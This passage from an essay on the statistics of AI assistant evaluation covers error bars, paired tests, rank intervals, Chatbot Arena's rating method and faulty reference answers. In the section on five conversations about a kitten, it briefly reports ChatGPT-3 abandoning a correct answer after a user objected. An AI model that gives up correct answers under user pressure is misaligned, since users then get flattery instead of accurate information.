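| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
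| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, clustering tripled the standard error. If every group has *m* questions and scores in the same group have an average correlation of *r*, clustering multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The results therefore correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The DROP value may be somewhat too high, because differences in the number of questions per passage also increase the clustered standard error.

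Nobody has published this correlation for the assistants in *The Battle of LLMs*. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 and 16 questions per passage, CoQA's standard error doubles from 0.92 to about 1.8 points. Using CoQA's average of 15 questions per conversation gives almost the same result. Rangapur and Rangapur do not say whether they used whole conversations. If they picked single questions from many passages, clustering would matter much less.

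### Comparing two systems on the same questions

A buyer compares two scores, and each has its own error. If the systems answered different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, that is about 2.5 points, so one system has to lead by about 5 points (1.96 × 2.5) before chance is an unlikely explanation.

If both systems answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each question and average the results. This paired difference usually has a smaller standard error, because a hard question lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference:

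SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r*_AB SE_A SE_B)

Here *r*_AB is the correlation between the two systems' scores. An evaluator who has the separate scores can put their differences straight into the ordinary or clustered formula without assuming a correlation.

If *r*_AB is 0.5, the standard error of the difference on CoQA is about 1.8 points and the necessary lead falls to about 3.6. This assumption fits Wang's more than 100,000 comparisons, where the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. But Wang looked mainly at models with similar scores and did not correct for clustering, so the correlation for commercial assistants on CoQA could be different.

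The next table shows how large a lead has to be to exceed chance. Every row assumes 80% accuracy, answers marked right or wrong, one answer per question and the same number of answers from both systems. The CoQA rows also assume 16 questions per passage, and the last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the systems.

| Corpus and answers | Assumed correlation within passages | Standard error of one score (points) | Lead needed, unpaired (points) | Lead needed, paired (points) |
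|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, 1,893 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| CoQA, 1,893 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| CoQA, 1,893 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| CoQA, 1,893 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| FaVIQ, 183 | Unrelated claims | 3.0 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

On FaVIQ, a lead must be about 8 points in an unpaired comparison, or 6 points in a paired one, to exceed chance. These figures may be too low because FaVIQ can contain several claims derived from the same question. All the thresholds apply to one comparison chosen in advance, and an evaluator who compares all ten pairs of five systems needs higher ones.

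In the study's scores, whether a gap exceeds chance depends on which pair of systems is compared. On CoQA, GPT-4 has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.30 and ChatGPT-3 has 0.11. Because ROUGE-1 lies between 0 and 1, these averages limit how much the scores can vary from question to question. If both systems answered about 1,900 questions, the gap is at least five standard errors, even with the strongest clustering in the table. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for GPT-4's lead, although a difference in reply length still is.

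GPT-4 leads Claude by only 0.005 on the same measure. Even without clustering, this lead would exceed chance only if the per-question differences had a standard deviation below 0.11. That is unlikely, since the scores of two correct replies to a question with a one-word reference answer can easily differ by more than 0.11 if one reply is longer.

### When the gap is too small to count

A gap within the range of chance doesn't show that two systems are equal, so it doesn't establish Rangapur and Rangapur's conclusion that Claude matches GPT-4. If one system's true lead on CoQA were 3.6 points, the threshold for exceeding chance in a paired test, about half of such tests would measure a smaller lead and fail to distinguish it from chance.

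To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead, the true lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Under the assumptions above, that is about 5 points on CoQA and 8 on FaVIQ, even with pairing. Miller turns the same reasoning into a formula for planning a test:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K*_A + *σ*_B²/*K*_B)/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest lead the evaluator wants to detect, *ω*² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the systems, and *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the variances of the two systems' repeated answers. *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers per question. In Miller's example, with *ω*² = 1/9 and no variation between repeated answers, detecting a 3-point lead requires 969 independent questions.

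Detecting a 2-point lead on CoQA would take about 12,500 questions on nearly 800 passages, given the assumed correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. An evaluator who supplies the earlier turns from the corpus could get the same precision from about 3,100 questions, each on a different passage.

To support the claim that two assistants are equally good, the evaluator has to choose a difference too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval stays within that distance of zero in both directions. If the paired interval on CoQA extends 3.6 points in each direction, even identical scores can't show that the systems are within 2 points of each other.

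### What repeating each question adds

Evaluators can also reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example with evenly spread chances, averaging *K* answers per question multiplies the variance of a system's score by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Asking twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

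Repetition helps more in a paired comparison. Wang considers models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the smallest lead a comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing alone, or averaging repeated answers alone, lowers this to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the chance variation from the choice of questions, since similar models tend to fail the same problems, and averaging removes much of the variation in the answers.

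Messing's experiment on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, seems to show the opposite. Asking every question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of requests first for more questions and then for different wordings of the instructions.

The two results are compatible. If an evaluator is limited to *B* answers from each system and asks each question *K* times, the variance of the paired difference is (*Kω*² + *σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)/*B*. This is smallest when *K* is 1, so a new question is always at least as useful as a repeat. Repeats become useful when the evaluator runs out of questions, as on HumanEval. Rangapur and Rangapur used only a small part of CoQA, so they could have gained more precision by adding passages.

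Repeated answers to one question form a group, just as questions about one passage do, so an evaluator must not count them as independent. Miller's threefold increase came from DROP's shared passages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a free program for these calculations, attributes it to repeated answers, but the same correction applies to both.

Asking the same question repeatedly also shows how consistent a system is, which an evaluator can't learn from new questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple tasks, grouped in families of four similar ones, and collected six answers to each task. The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right, but the chance of answering all four tasks in a family correctly four times each averaged only 85.8%.

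If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 61%. The models did better, at 85.8%, because their errors were concentrated on certain tasks. The full set of tasks was also harder for models than most simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several test models had got wrong. A buyer who needs the right answer every time still learns more from the 85.8% than from the 97%.

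### Near-perfect scores and very small tests

When two systems get nearly everything right, most questions provide no evidence about which is better. Suppose A gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong and B gets 30 wrong. If B also gets those 20 wrong, the systems differ on only ten questions, and A is right on all ten. If the two systems were equally good, one or the other would be right on all ten about 0.2% of the time.

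Suppose assistant A answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly and assistant B answers 970. If B misses every question that A misses, they differ on only 10 questions, and A gets all 10 right. Equally good assistants would produce a split that uneven about 0.2% of the time. If A and B never miss the same question, they differ on 50 questions, of which A gets 30 right and B 20. Equally good assistants would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that A is better.

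McNemar's test, one of the methods in Chandrahas's program, uses this principle. It ignores the questions that both systems got right or both got wrong, and treats each of the others as a coin toss. If A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone on *c*, the difference exceeds chance at the 5% level when |*b* − *c*|/√(*b* + *c*) is above about 1.96. When *b* + *c* is below 25, the program calculates the probability exactly. One system would win all five of five such questions by chance 6% of the time, and all six of six 3% of the time, so at least six are needed. The test assumes that questions are unrelated, but many CoQA questions share a passage, so the evaluator would also have to allow for that.

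The usual formula for the standard error is also unreliable for very small tests. If an assistant answers all 22 questions correctly, the formula gives zero, as if the assistant could never fail. The Wilson interval, another method in the program, avoids this. For a perfect score, its lower limit is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²), so 22 correct answers out of 22 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 85%. With 183 out of 183, the lower limit is 98%.

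Some developers prefer small tests with very hard tasks, which a model can't solve by guessing. Wang agrees that solving one important open problem would be convincing by itself. But when systems solve some of the tasks and fail on others, the results are as noisy as those of any other small test. The exception doesn't apply to questions about a short story, since even a weak system will answer some of them correctly.

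### Prompts and model judges

The formulas so far treat the evaluator's instructions and scoring method as fixed. Messing measured how much the results depend on these choices. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices, so the corrected error bars were about two to three times as wide.

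The source of the extra variation depends on the test. In the safety application, differences between the three model judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. MMLU needs no judge because its questions are multiple-choice, and about 80% of its variance came from the questions. Accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores.

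Adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge and wording. Simulations by Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% intervals included the average result across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time in tests of 2,000 comparisons, and more often in tests of 100. The larger tests produced narrower intervals around a result that still depended on the judge and wording chosen. In the safety application, using three judges and three wordings roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

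Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out when the same judge grades one model before and after a change. They may not cancel out between two companies' assistants, for example if the judge prefers long replies and one assistant writes longer ones. Error bars don't account for wrong reference answers, questions unlike those that customers ask, contamination of the training data with test questions, or updates to an assistant after the test.

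### Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test how consumer chatbots' answers change from day to day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) presents the first results. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

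The staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. There were also a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

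If a chatbot answers a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the change may be due to chance or to version drift. Suppose it is asked the same question daily for 70 days and has a constant 90% chance of answering correctly. On average, it will be wrong on seven days, switch between right and wrong about 12 times, and go from wrong on a Sunday to right on the following Monday about once. Since Full Fact found only a few clear failures, most of the real answers were probably steadier than in this example. But chance would produce an isolated reversal like this, so it isn't evidence of an update.

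The pattern over many days is more informative. If a chatbot answers correctly for 35 days and incorrectly for the next 35, something has almost certainly changed, even with only one answer a day. The model, its hidden instructions or the web pages it finds might have changed. The correct answer might also have changed. If the government changes the rules on voter ID overnight, a chatbot that repeats yesterday's correct answer is now wrong.

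Evaluators need several answers to each question on the same day, each from a new chat, to separate chance from drift within a few days. If a chatbot has a constant 90% chance of answering a question correctly, two of its answers will disagree in correctness about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whether on the same day or different days. More disagreement between days than within them points to a change. Kaplan's null test can show how much disagreement to expect without a change.

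If the five answers to a question each day are independent and the chance of a correct one is constant, the probability that all five are wrong on Sunday and all five are right on Monday is at most about one in 1,000. But ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions contain about 1,500 pairs of consecutive days, so such a change could still occur by chance, and evaluators should also check that the new answer lasts. Answers from the same day may not be independent either, since they can draw on the same search results or be affected by the same server fault.

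Evaluators can narrow down the cause of a change by putting the same questions to a dated snapshot of the model through the API, with web search turned off. If the chatbot's answers change while the snapshot's stay the same, the change probably lies in the product or its search results. If the snapshot's scores change too, the marking may have become stricter or more lenient. Markers should therefore see the answers in random order and without dates, each with the facts that were correct on the day it was given.

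Repeating the questions for ten weeks also provides less information about other questions than the number of answers suggests. Seventy daily answers to 22 questions make 1,540 answers per chatbot. If they were all independent and half were right, the standard error would be 1.3 points. With Miller's evenly spread chances, it is about 6 points, because there are still only 22 questions. For a single day, it is about 11. But to judge whether a chatbot can be trusted on voter ID, the relevant evidence is its 70 answers to that question.

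## When score differences support a ranking

A paired difference can show that one assistant leads another by more than chance would explain. A full ranking of five assistants depends on ten such differences, one for each pair, and the results may not support them all. Suppose assistants A, B and C score 80%, 77% and 74%, and a lead has to be 5 points to exceed chance. A is ahead of C, but the test can't separate B from either of them. Ranking them first, second and third would imply two differences that the test did not find. Ranking A and B joint first would still imply that B is ahead of C.

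Clear score differences don't always produce a single ranking. If three assistants rank A, B, C on one corpus, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B on two of the three corpora, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. An evaluator can still rank the three overall, but the order will depend on how much weight each corpus gets.

### One corpus, four orders

The scores that Rangapur and Rangapur report for FaVIQ, the corpus of claims to verify, put the same five systems in several different orders.

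| Score on FaVIQ | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Gemini 0.044 | Mixtral 0.042 | Claude 0.036 | GPT-4 0.033 | ChatGPT-3 0.017 |
| METEOR | Claude 0.041 | GPT-4 0.039 | ChatGPT-3 0.018 | Gemini 0.012 | Mixtral 0.011 |
| ROUGE-1 | GPT-4 0.040 | Claude 0.038 | ChatGPT-3 0.032 | Gemini 0.029 | Mixtral 0.028 |
| TER (lower is better) | Claude 3.08 | GPT-4 3.11 | Gemini 3.12 | Mixtral 3.15 | ChatGPT-3 3.36 |

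Mixtral ranks first and Claude last on Jaccard, a fifth score. Every system except ChatGPT-3 therefore ranks first on FaVIQ by at least one of the study's eight scores.

An evaluator could justify relying on one score by showing that it agrees with human judgement better than the other scores on a sample of the same replies. The human ratings that Rangapur and Wang collected in 2023 could have served this purpose, at least for the two OpenAI systems. For FaVIQ, the obvious choice is the share of correct labels. The evaluator also has to choose the score before seeing the results. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator chose it because it favoured the winner.

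Averaging the eight scores avoids the choice, but their scales differ, so TER values around 3 would outweigh Jaccard values around 0.0002. The evaluator could instead average each system's places, which gives GPT-4 an average of 1.9 on FaVIQ, Claude 2.3, Gemini 3.3, Mixtral 3.6 and ChatGPT-3 4.0. But then GPT-4's tiny lead over Gemini on TER counts for one place, and so does its lead over ChatGPT-3 on METEOR, where its score is more than twice as high. Several of the eight scores also measure word overlap in slightly different ways, so the average counts it several times.

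### Three hundred and twenty comparisons

The study's table allows 320 comparisons, from ten pairs of systems, four corpora and eight scores. If no two systems really differed and a reader tested every gap at the usual 5% level, about 16 would still appear significant. The number could be much higher or lower in any one study because the scores rise and fall together. For example, a few lucky replies from Claude would improve its BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores at the same time.

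The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. A gap then has to be about 2.8 standard errors with ten comparisons and about 3.8 with 320, instead of 1.96 for a single comparison. On CoQA, under the same assumptions as before, the required lead rises from 3.6 points for a single paired comparison to about 5.2 for ten comparisons and 7 for 320.

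Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. Suppose the three smallest of ten *p*-values are 0.001, 0.0054 and 0.02. Their thresholds are 0.005, 0.0056 and 0.0063, so the first two differences are significant under Holm's method, but only the first is under Bonferroni's.

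Either correction makes real differences harder to detect. An evaluator who names one corpus and one score in advance as the main result needs to correct for only ten comparisons, and can present the other 310 as exploratory.

### Ranges of ranks

An evaluator can report the range of places a system might plausibly occupy instead of a single place. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calculates such ranges from corrected pairwise tests. A system's best possible place is one plus the number of systems significantly better than it. Its worst possible place is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse than it. In the example with scores of 80%, 77% and 74%, A's range is 1–2, B's is 1–3 and C's is 2–3.

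The width of a range depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models' results on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as separate evidence, they could clearly distinguish the models, but the order applied only to those questions and prompts. When they asked how the models would compare on new subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

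The ranges were again narrow when generalising to new prompts, even with only 57 prompts, so the order depended more on the subject than on the prompt. On virology alone, almost no differences between models were significant. With so many answers, even very small gaps can be significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a lead exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 percentage points.

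A buyer usually wants to know how the assistants will rank on a task that nobody has tested. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini combine the ranges from several tasks to predict a model's place on a new one. The method needs at least three tasks, and many more for a strong guarantee that the predicted range will contain the model's place. With *N* tasks, the guarantee can be at most 1 − 2/(*N* + 1) unless the range includes every place. The four corpora in *The Battle of LLMs* could support a guarantee of no more than 60%, and 90% would take at least 19 corpora. The new task must also come from the same population as the old ones, which is hard to argue for a collection that mixes stories, fact-checking and multiple-choice questions.

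A common shortcut is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator randomly resamples the test questions many times and records how much each model's rank varies. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, when some models were tied, bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from pairwise tests.

Two other papers address situations that don't arise with a fixed test. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) gives ranges for leaderboards that keep receiving new data, where someone who checks every day has many chances to see a false lead. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) computes a separate range for each prompt and calls the order of two models "unresolved" if the interval for their difference includes zero.

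### Prompts, judges and weights

Recent studies differ on how much the prompt matters, partly because they change different things. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared five ways of prompting six models. With the best-performing prompt, average accuracy rose by 6% and the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks. The reasoning model o3 Mini gained less than the others, and its average lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank. A comparison using only one basic prompt would therefore have favoured o3 Mini.

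*The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded benchmark problems. Across eight models and three benchmarks, accuracy differed by an average of 74.7 percentage points between the best and worst valid phrasings. That gap can only grow as researchers try more phrasings, and an ordinary change of wording should have a much smaller effect. The gap also doesn't show how often the models changed rank, since a phrasing that lowers every model's accuracy can leave their order intact.

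*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Individual models still moved by as many as seven places in the ranking, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. The groups at the top and bottom stayed the same with all three prompts.

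If a language model marks the answers, the wording of its instructions can also change the order. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had one judge mark four models' answers under five versions of the same instructions. On SQuAD v2, where the judge only had to decide whether an answer about a passage was correct, GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On average, two versions of the instructions agreed on the order of only about 59% of model pairs (Kendall's τ = 0.18), compared with about half for unrelated orders. Each ranking used only 100 answers per model, so the differences between models may have been too small to justify any order.

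Changing the weight given to each corpus can also reverse a ranking, without any new data. If the four corpora in *The Battle of LLMs* count equally, Gemini's average BLEU is 0.0313 and Mixtral's is 0.0308. If each corpus counts in proportion to its number of responses, Mixtral leads by 0.0253 to 0.0249. Equal weights give one FaVIQ response about 31 times the influence of one DialFact response, while weighting by responses makes DialFact count for half the result. A buyer interested in conversation would do better to look mainly at CoQA than at either average.

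### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes, without any reference answers. The visitors write their own prompts, don't know which two models they are comparing, and can declare a tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe how the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their wins and losses. On the scale that Arena displays, a model with rating *R*_A beats one with rating *R*_B with probability

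1/(1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

The software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. Because only the differences between ratings matter, the operators set the scale by fixing Mixtral 8x7B's rating at 1,114.

The formula can compare models that were never tested against each other. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, it predicts A will beat C in about 69%. But this assumes preferences form an order. If voters prefer A for programming, B for poetry and C for advice, one rating per model can't describe those preferences. Other formulas can give different results. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Chatbot Arena once used Elo, the chess rating system, whose rankings depend on a setting for how much each result changes a rating.

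A large number of votes doesn't guarantee a clear winner. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones, and found that removing just two changed first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader from GPT-4 to Claude. The Arena result means that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and that the site had no good reason to put either first. It doesn't mean that removing two random votes would usually change the leader, because the researchers were looking for the worst case.

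Since changing its ranking method, Arena has reported such ties by giving every model a "rank spread", the range of places that the models' confidence intervals allow. On Arena's leaderboard in November 2026, the first two models, both from Google, had ratings of 1526 and 1522, and each had a rank spread of 1–3. The model in 24th place had received only 3,995 votes and could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th. The gap between first and tenth place was 29 points, so voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 54% of the time.

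### Private tests and published scores

The best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena is that it let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, after examining data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

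Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is probably due partly to luck. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing more versions raised the best score considerably, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

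LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By its calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It said that any provider could test multiple versions and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped.

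Luck alone could plausibly produce the operators' figure. The best of 50 equally good versions will score about 2.25 standard errors above their average. Models with a little over 3,000 votes on the November 2026 leaderboard have confidence intervals of about ±11 points, which implies a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the expected gain is about 12 points. A gain of even 11 points would raise how often voters prefer a model by less than two percentage points, but on this crowded leaderboard it would lift the model from 22nd place to about 9th.

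Even after new votes remove the effect of luck, a company still has an advantage from choosing the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues warn that companies may adapt their models to the site. As they increased the amount of Arena data used to train a model, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment shows that a model can improve on Arena's kind of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

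In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the ranking site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. They then added the publicly downloadable version to the site. A developer who chose Llama 4 because of the first score would have got a different model from the one tested.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the site began weighting votes so that models with many matches no longer dominated the calculation. Since September 2025, when a model's votes came from before its release, the site has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company whose unreleased model appears on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. All companies may still test several versions privately, and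 Arena shares those results only with them, although Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published. The new rules mostly address scores that are high by chance, and companies can still select whichever version voters prefer.

### What voters reward

Arena has two advantages over a fixed corpus. Its prompts come from people who want something from the assistant, and new ones arrive every day, so a developer can't train on all of them in advance. Since May 2026, its leaderboard has also moved closer to real conversation by including votes from ongoing chats that the site turns into a comparison between two models partway through. Arena found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and it adjusted the ratings for both biases.

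The votes measure which reply people prefer, but that reply may not be correct. A user who asks for a voting deadline usually doesn't know it, and may choose a confident wrong date over a cautious reply that links to the official website. Many other prompts have no correct answer. Huang and colleagues mention poetry and film recommendations among the site's common topics.

The appearance of replies also affects the votes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, adjusted the ratings for reply length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tied for first place with OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. The adjustment can't fully separate style from substance, since the added content may be what makes a longer reply better. Still, it shows that some rankings depended on presentation.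 A lead in the votes is therefore more convincing if the assistant also leads on overlap scores, which penalize long replies.

### Orders that hold

A ranking is more trustworthy when the score gaps are large and recur under different conditions. For example, when Wang and colleagues compared APIs with consumer products, the two rankings agreed far more closely on a test with widely spread scores than on one where all the scores were close.

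In *The Battle of LLMs*, GPT-4 and Claude both beat the other three systems in 27 of the 32 combinations of corpus and score. The exceptions are BLEU on FaVIQ, BARTScore on DialFact, and Jaccard on every corpus but CoQA. Within the two groups, the order is much less consistent. GPT-4 beats Claude in 20 combinations and loses in 12, usually by less than 5%, and Gemini beats Mixtral in 15 and loses in 17.

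The results therefore suggest that GPT-4 and Claude rank first or second and the others third to fifth, although nobody can calculate proper rank intervals without the scores for individual questions. The 27 combinations are also weaker evidence than 27 separate tests. If GPT-4 and Claude gave shorter replies, that alone could have improved most of their scores on all four corpora. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to count correct answers and check that the same two groups appear with other prompts. Even then, these scores would give a buyer little reason to prefer either GPT-4 or Claude over the other, and the buyer could reasonably decide on price or speed.

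## What wrong answers reveal about the models

A buyer who can't choose between GPT-4 and Claude by their scores might compare their mistakes. Two assistants that are right equally often can fail on different questions, and some failures do more harm than others. Rangapur and Rangapur encourage this comparison by presenting wrong answers as a guide to where the models tend to err.

Wrong answers can support claims of different strength. An evaluator needs only a correct reference answer and a fair reading of the reply to show that an assistant got one question wrong. Showing that it does worse on a certain kind of question, such as questions about feelings, requires error rates for that kind and for others. Showing that it fails because of its training or design also requires ruling out other causes, which is much harder from the outside.

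### Five conversations about a kitten

Rangapur and Rangapur reprint CoQA's story about Cotton and a short conversation about it with each of the five systems. In the story, being different from her family made Cotton "quite sad". But when the researchers asked whether Cotton was happy that she looked different, all five systems replied "Yes, Cotton was happy." The study's table also lists "Yes" as the answer, so by that standard all five were right.

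CoQA includes four people's answers to this question, and all four are "no". The table's answer and the five replies are wrong. The question is about how Cotton felt when she looked different, and the story is clear about that. Someone who thinks only of the last line, where she decides that she likes being special, could defend "yes".

Such a slip can reverse the scoring. If the reference answer is "yes", the wrong reply "Yes, Cotton was happy" gets a word-overlap F1 of 0.4, and the correct reply "No, Cotton was sad" gets 0. With CoQA's own answer, "no", the two scores swap. Readers can't tell whether the slip affects only the printed table or also the data behind the ranking.

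The replies are also surprisingly alike. The study prints 20 of them, four from each system, but they contain only seven different sentences. ChatGPT-3, Mixtral and Claude give the same four replies. The printed replies are three to six words long, whereas the TER scores on CoQA suggest that the scored replies averaged around 30 words. Either the researchers prompted the systems differently for these examples, or the examples are not typical of the replies they scored.

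Rangapur and Wang published an earlier version of this conversation with ChatGPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it differs from the 2024 version in two places. In the 2023 version, when the user objected that Cotton was sad, GPT-4 still answered that she was happy. In the 2024 version it replies, "I'm sorry, but Cotton was sad", which agrees with the user but is worded like a disagreement. In the 2023 version, ChatGPT-3 correctly answered that Cotton did not live alone, but when the user asked it to correct itself, it changed its answer and said that she did. In the 2024 version its answer is that she lived with her family.

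The researchers may have asked the questions again or edited the table, but the 2024 paper doesn't explain the changes. The 2023 conversations hinted at a difference between the systems, since one stuck to a mistake and the other abandoned a correct answer, but the later conversations show almost no difference. They also don't support the advice that outside knowledge sources would help, because the systems already had the story containing the answer.

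### Faulty reference answers

Wrong reference answers also occur in the most widely used tests. *On your marks*, a 2024 article on AI benchmarks, reports that Aryo Gema and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh checked MMLU and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled and 26% of those on logical fallacies. Some questions had no correct answer and others had more than one. These are probably among the worst subjects, so the error rate for the whole test may be much lower. Virology is also the subject on which Neuhof and Benjamini found almost no significant differences between models, and faulty questions may be part of the reason.

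As assistants improve, faulty reference answers cause a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and a share *f* of the reference answers are wrong. An assistant whose true accuracy is *p* will appear to make mistakes on a share *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of the questions. The first term is the share of questions on which a correct answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the references are wrong, these correct answers make up 17% of the apparent mistakes of an assistant with 80% accuracy, 50% at 95% accuracy, and 84% at 99% accuracy.

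Questions that every system gets wrong are a good place to look for faulty reference answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that every model got wrong. On one question, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 of them did. The models may share a misconception, but an evaluator should first check whether the reference answer is correct.

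The evaluator should check a random sample of the answers marked correct as well as the apparent mistakes, because a faulty reference can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct, as it did with Cotton. Ideally, people who haven't seen the reference would help check the sample.

A model is a risky substitute for people in deciding which answers are correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used strong models' answers as the answer key for other models. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because the key contained some of the same mistakes. It made stronger models look less accurate, because the key was wrong on questions they got right.

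### Sorting mistakes into kinds

About half of all CoQA questions contain a word such as "he" or "it", so an assistant that made mistakes at random would make about half of them on these questions. The same share in a real assistant's results is not evidence of a weakness with pronouns. To test for one, the evaluator has to compare the error rate on these questions with the rate on the rest.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by testing whether a model's win rate in one category of prompts differs from its win rate in all the others. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing and analysis, but none was in the top 20 overall. The paper examined this category because its ranking differed most from the overall one, so part of the difference may be luck.

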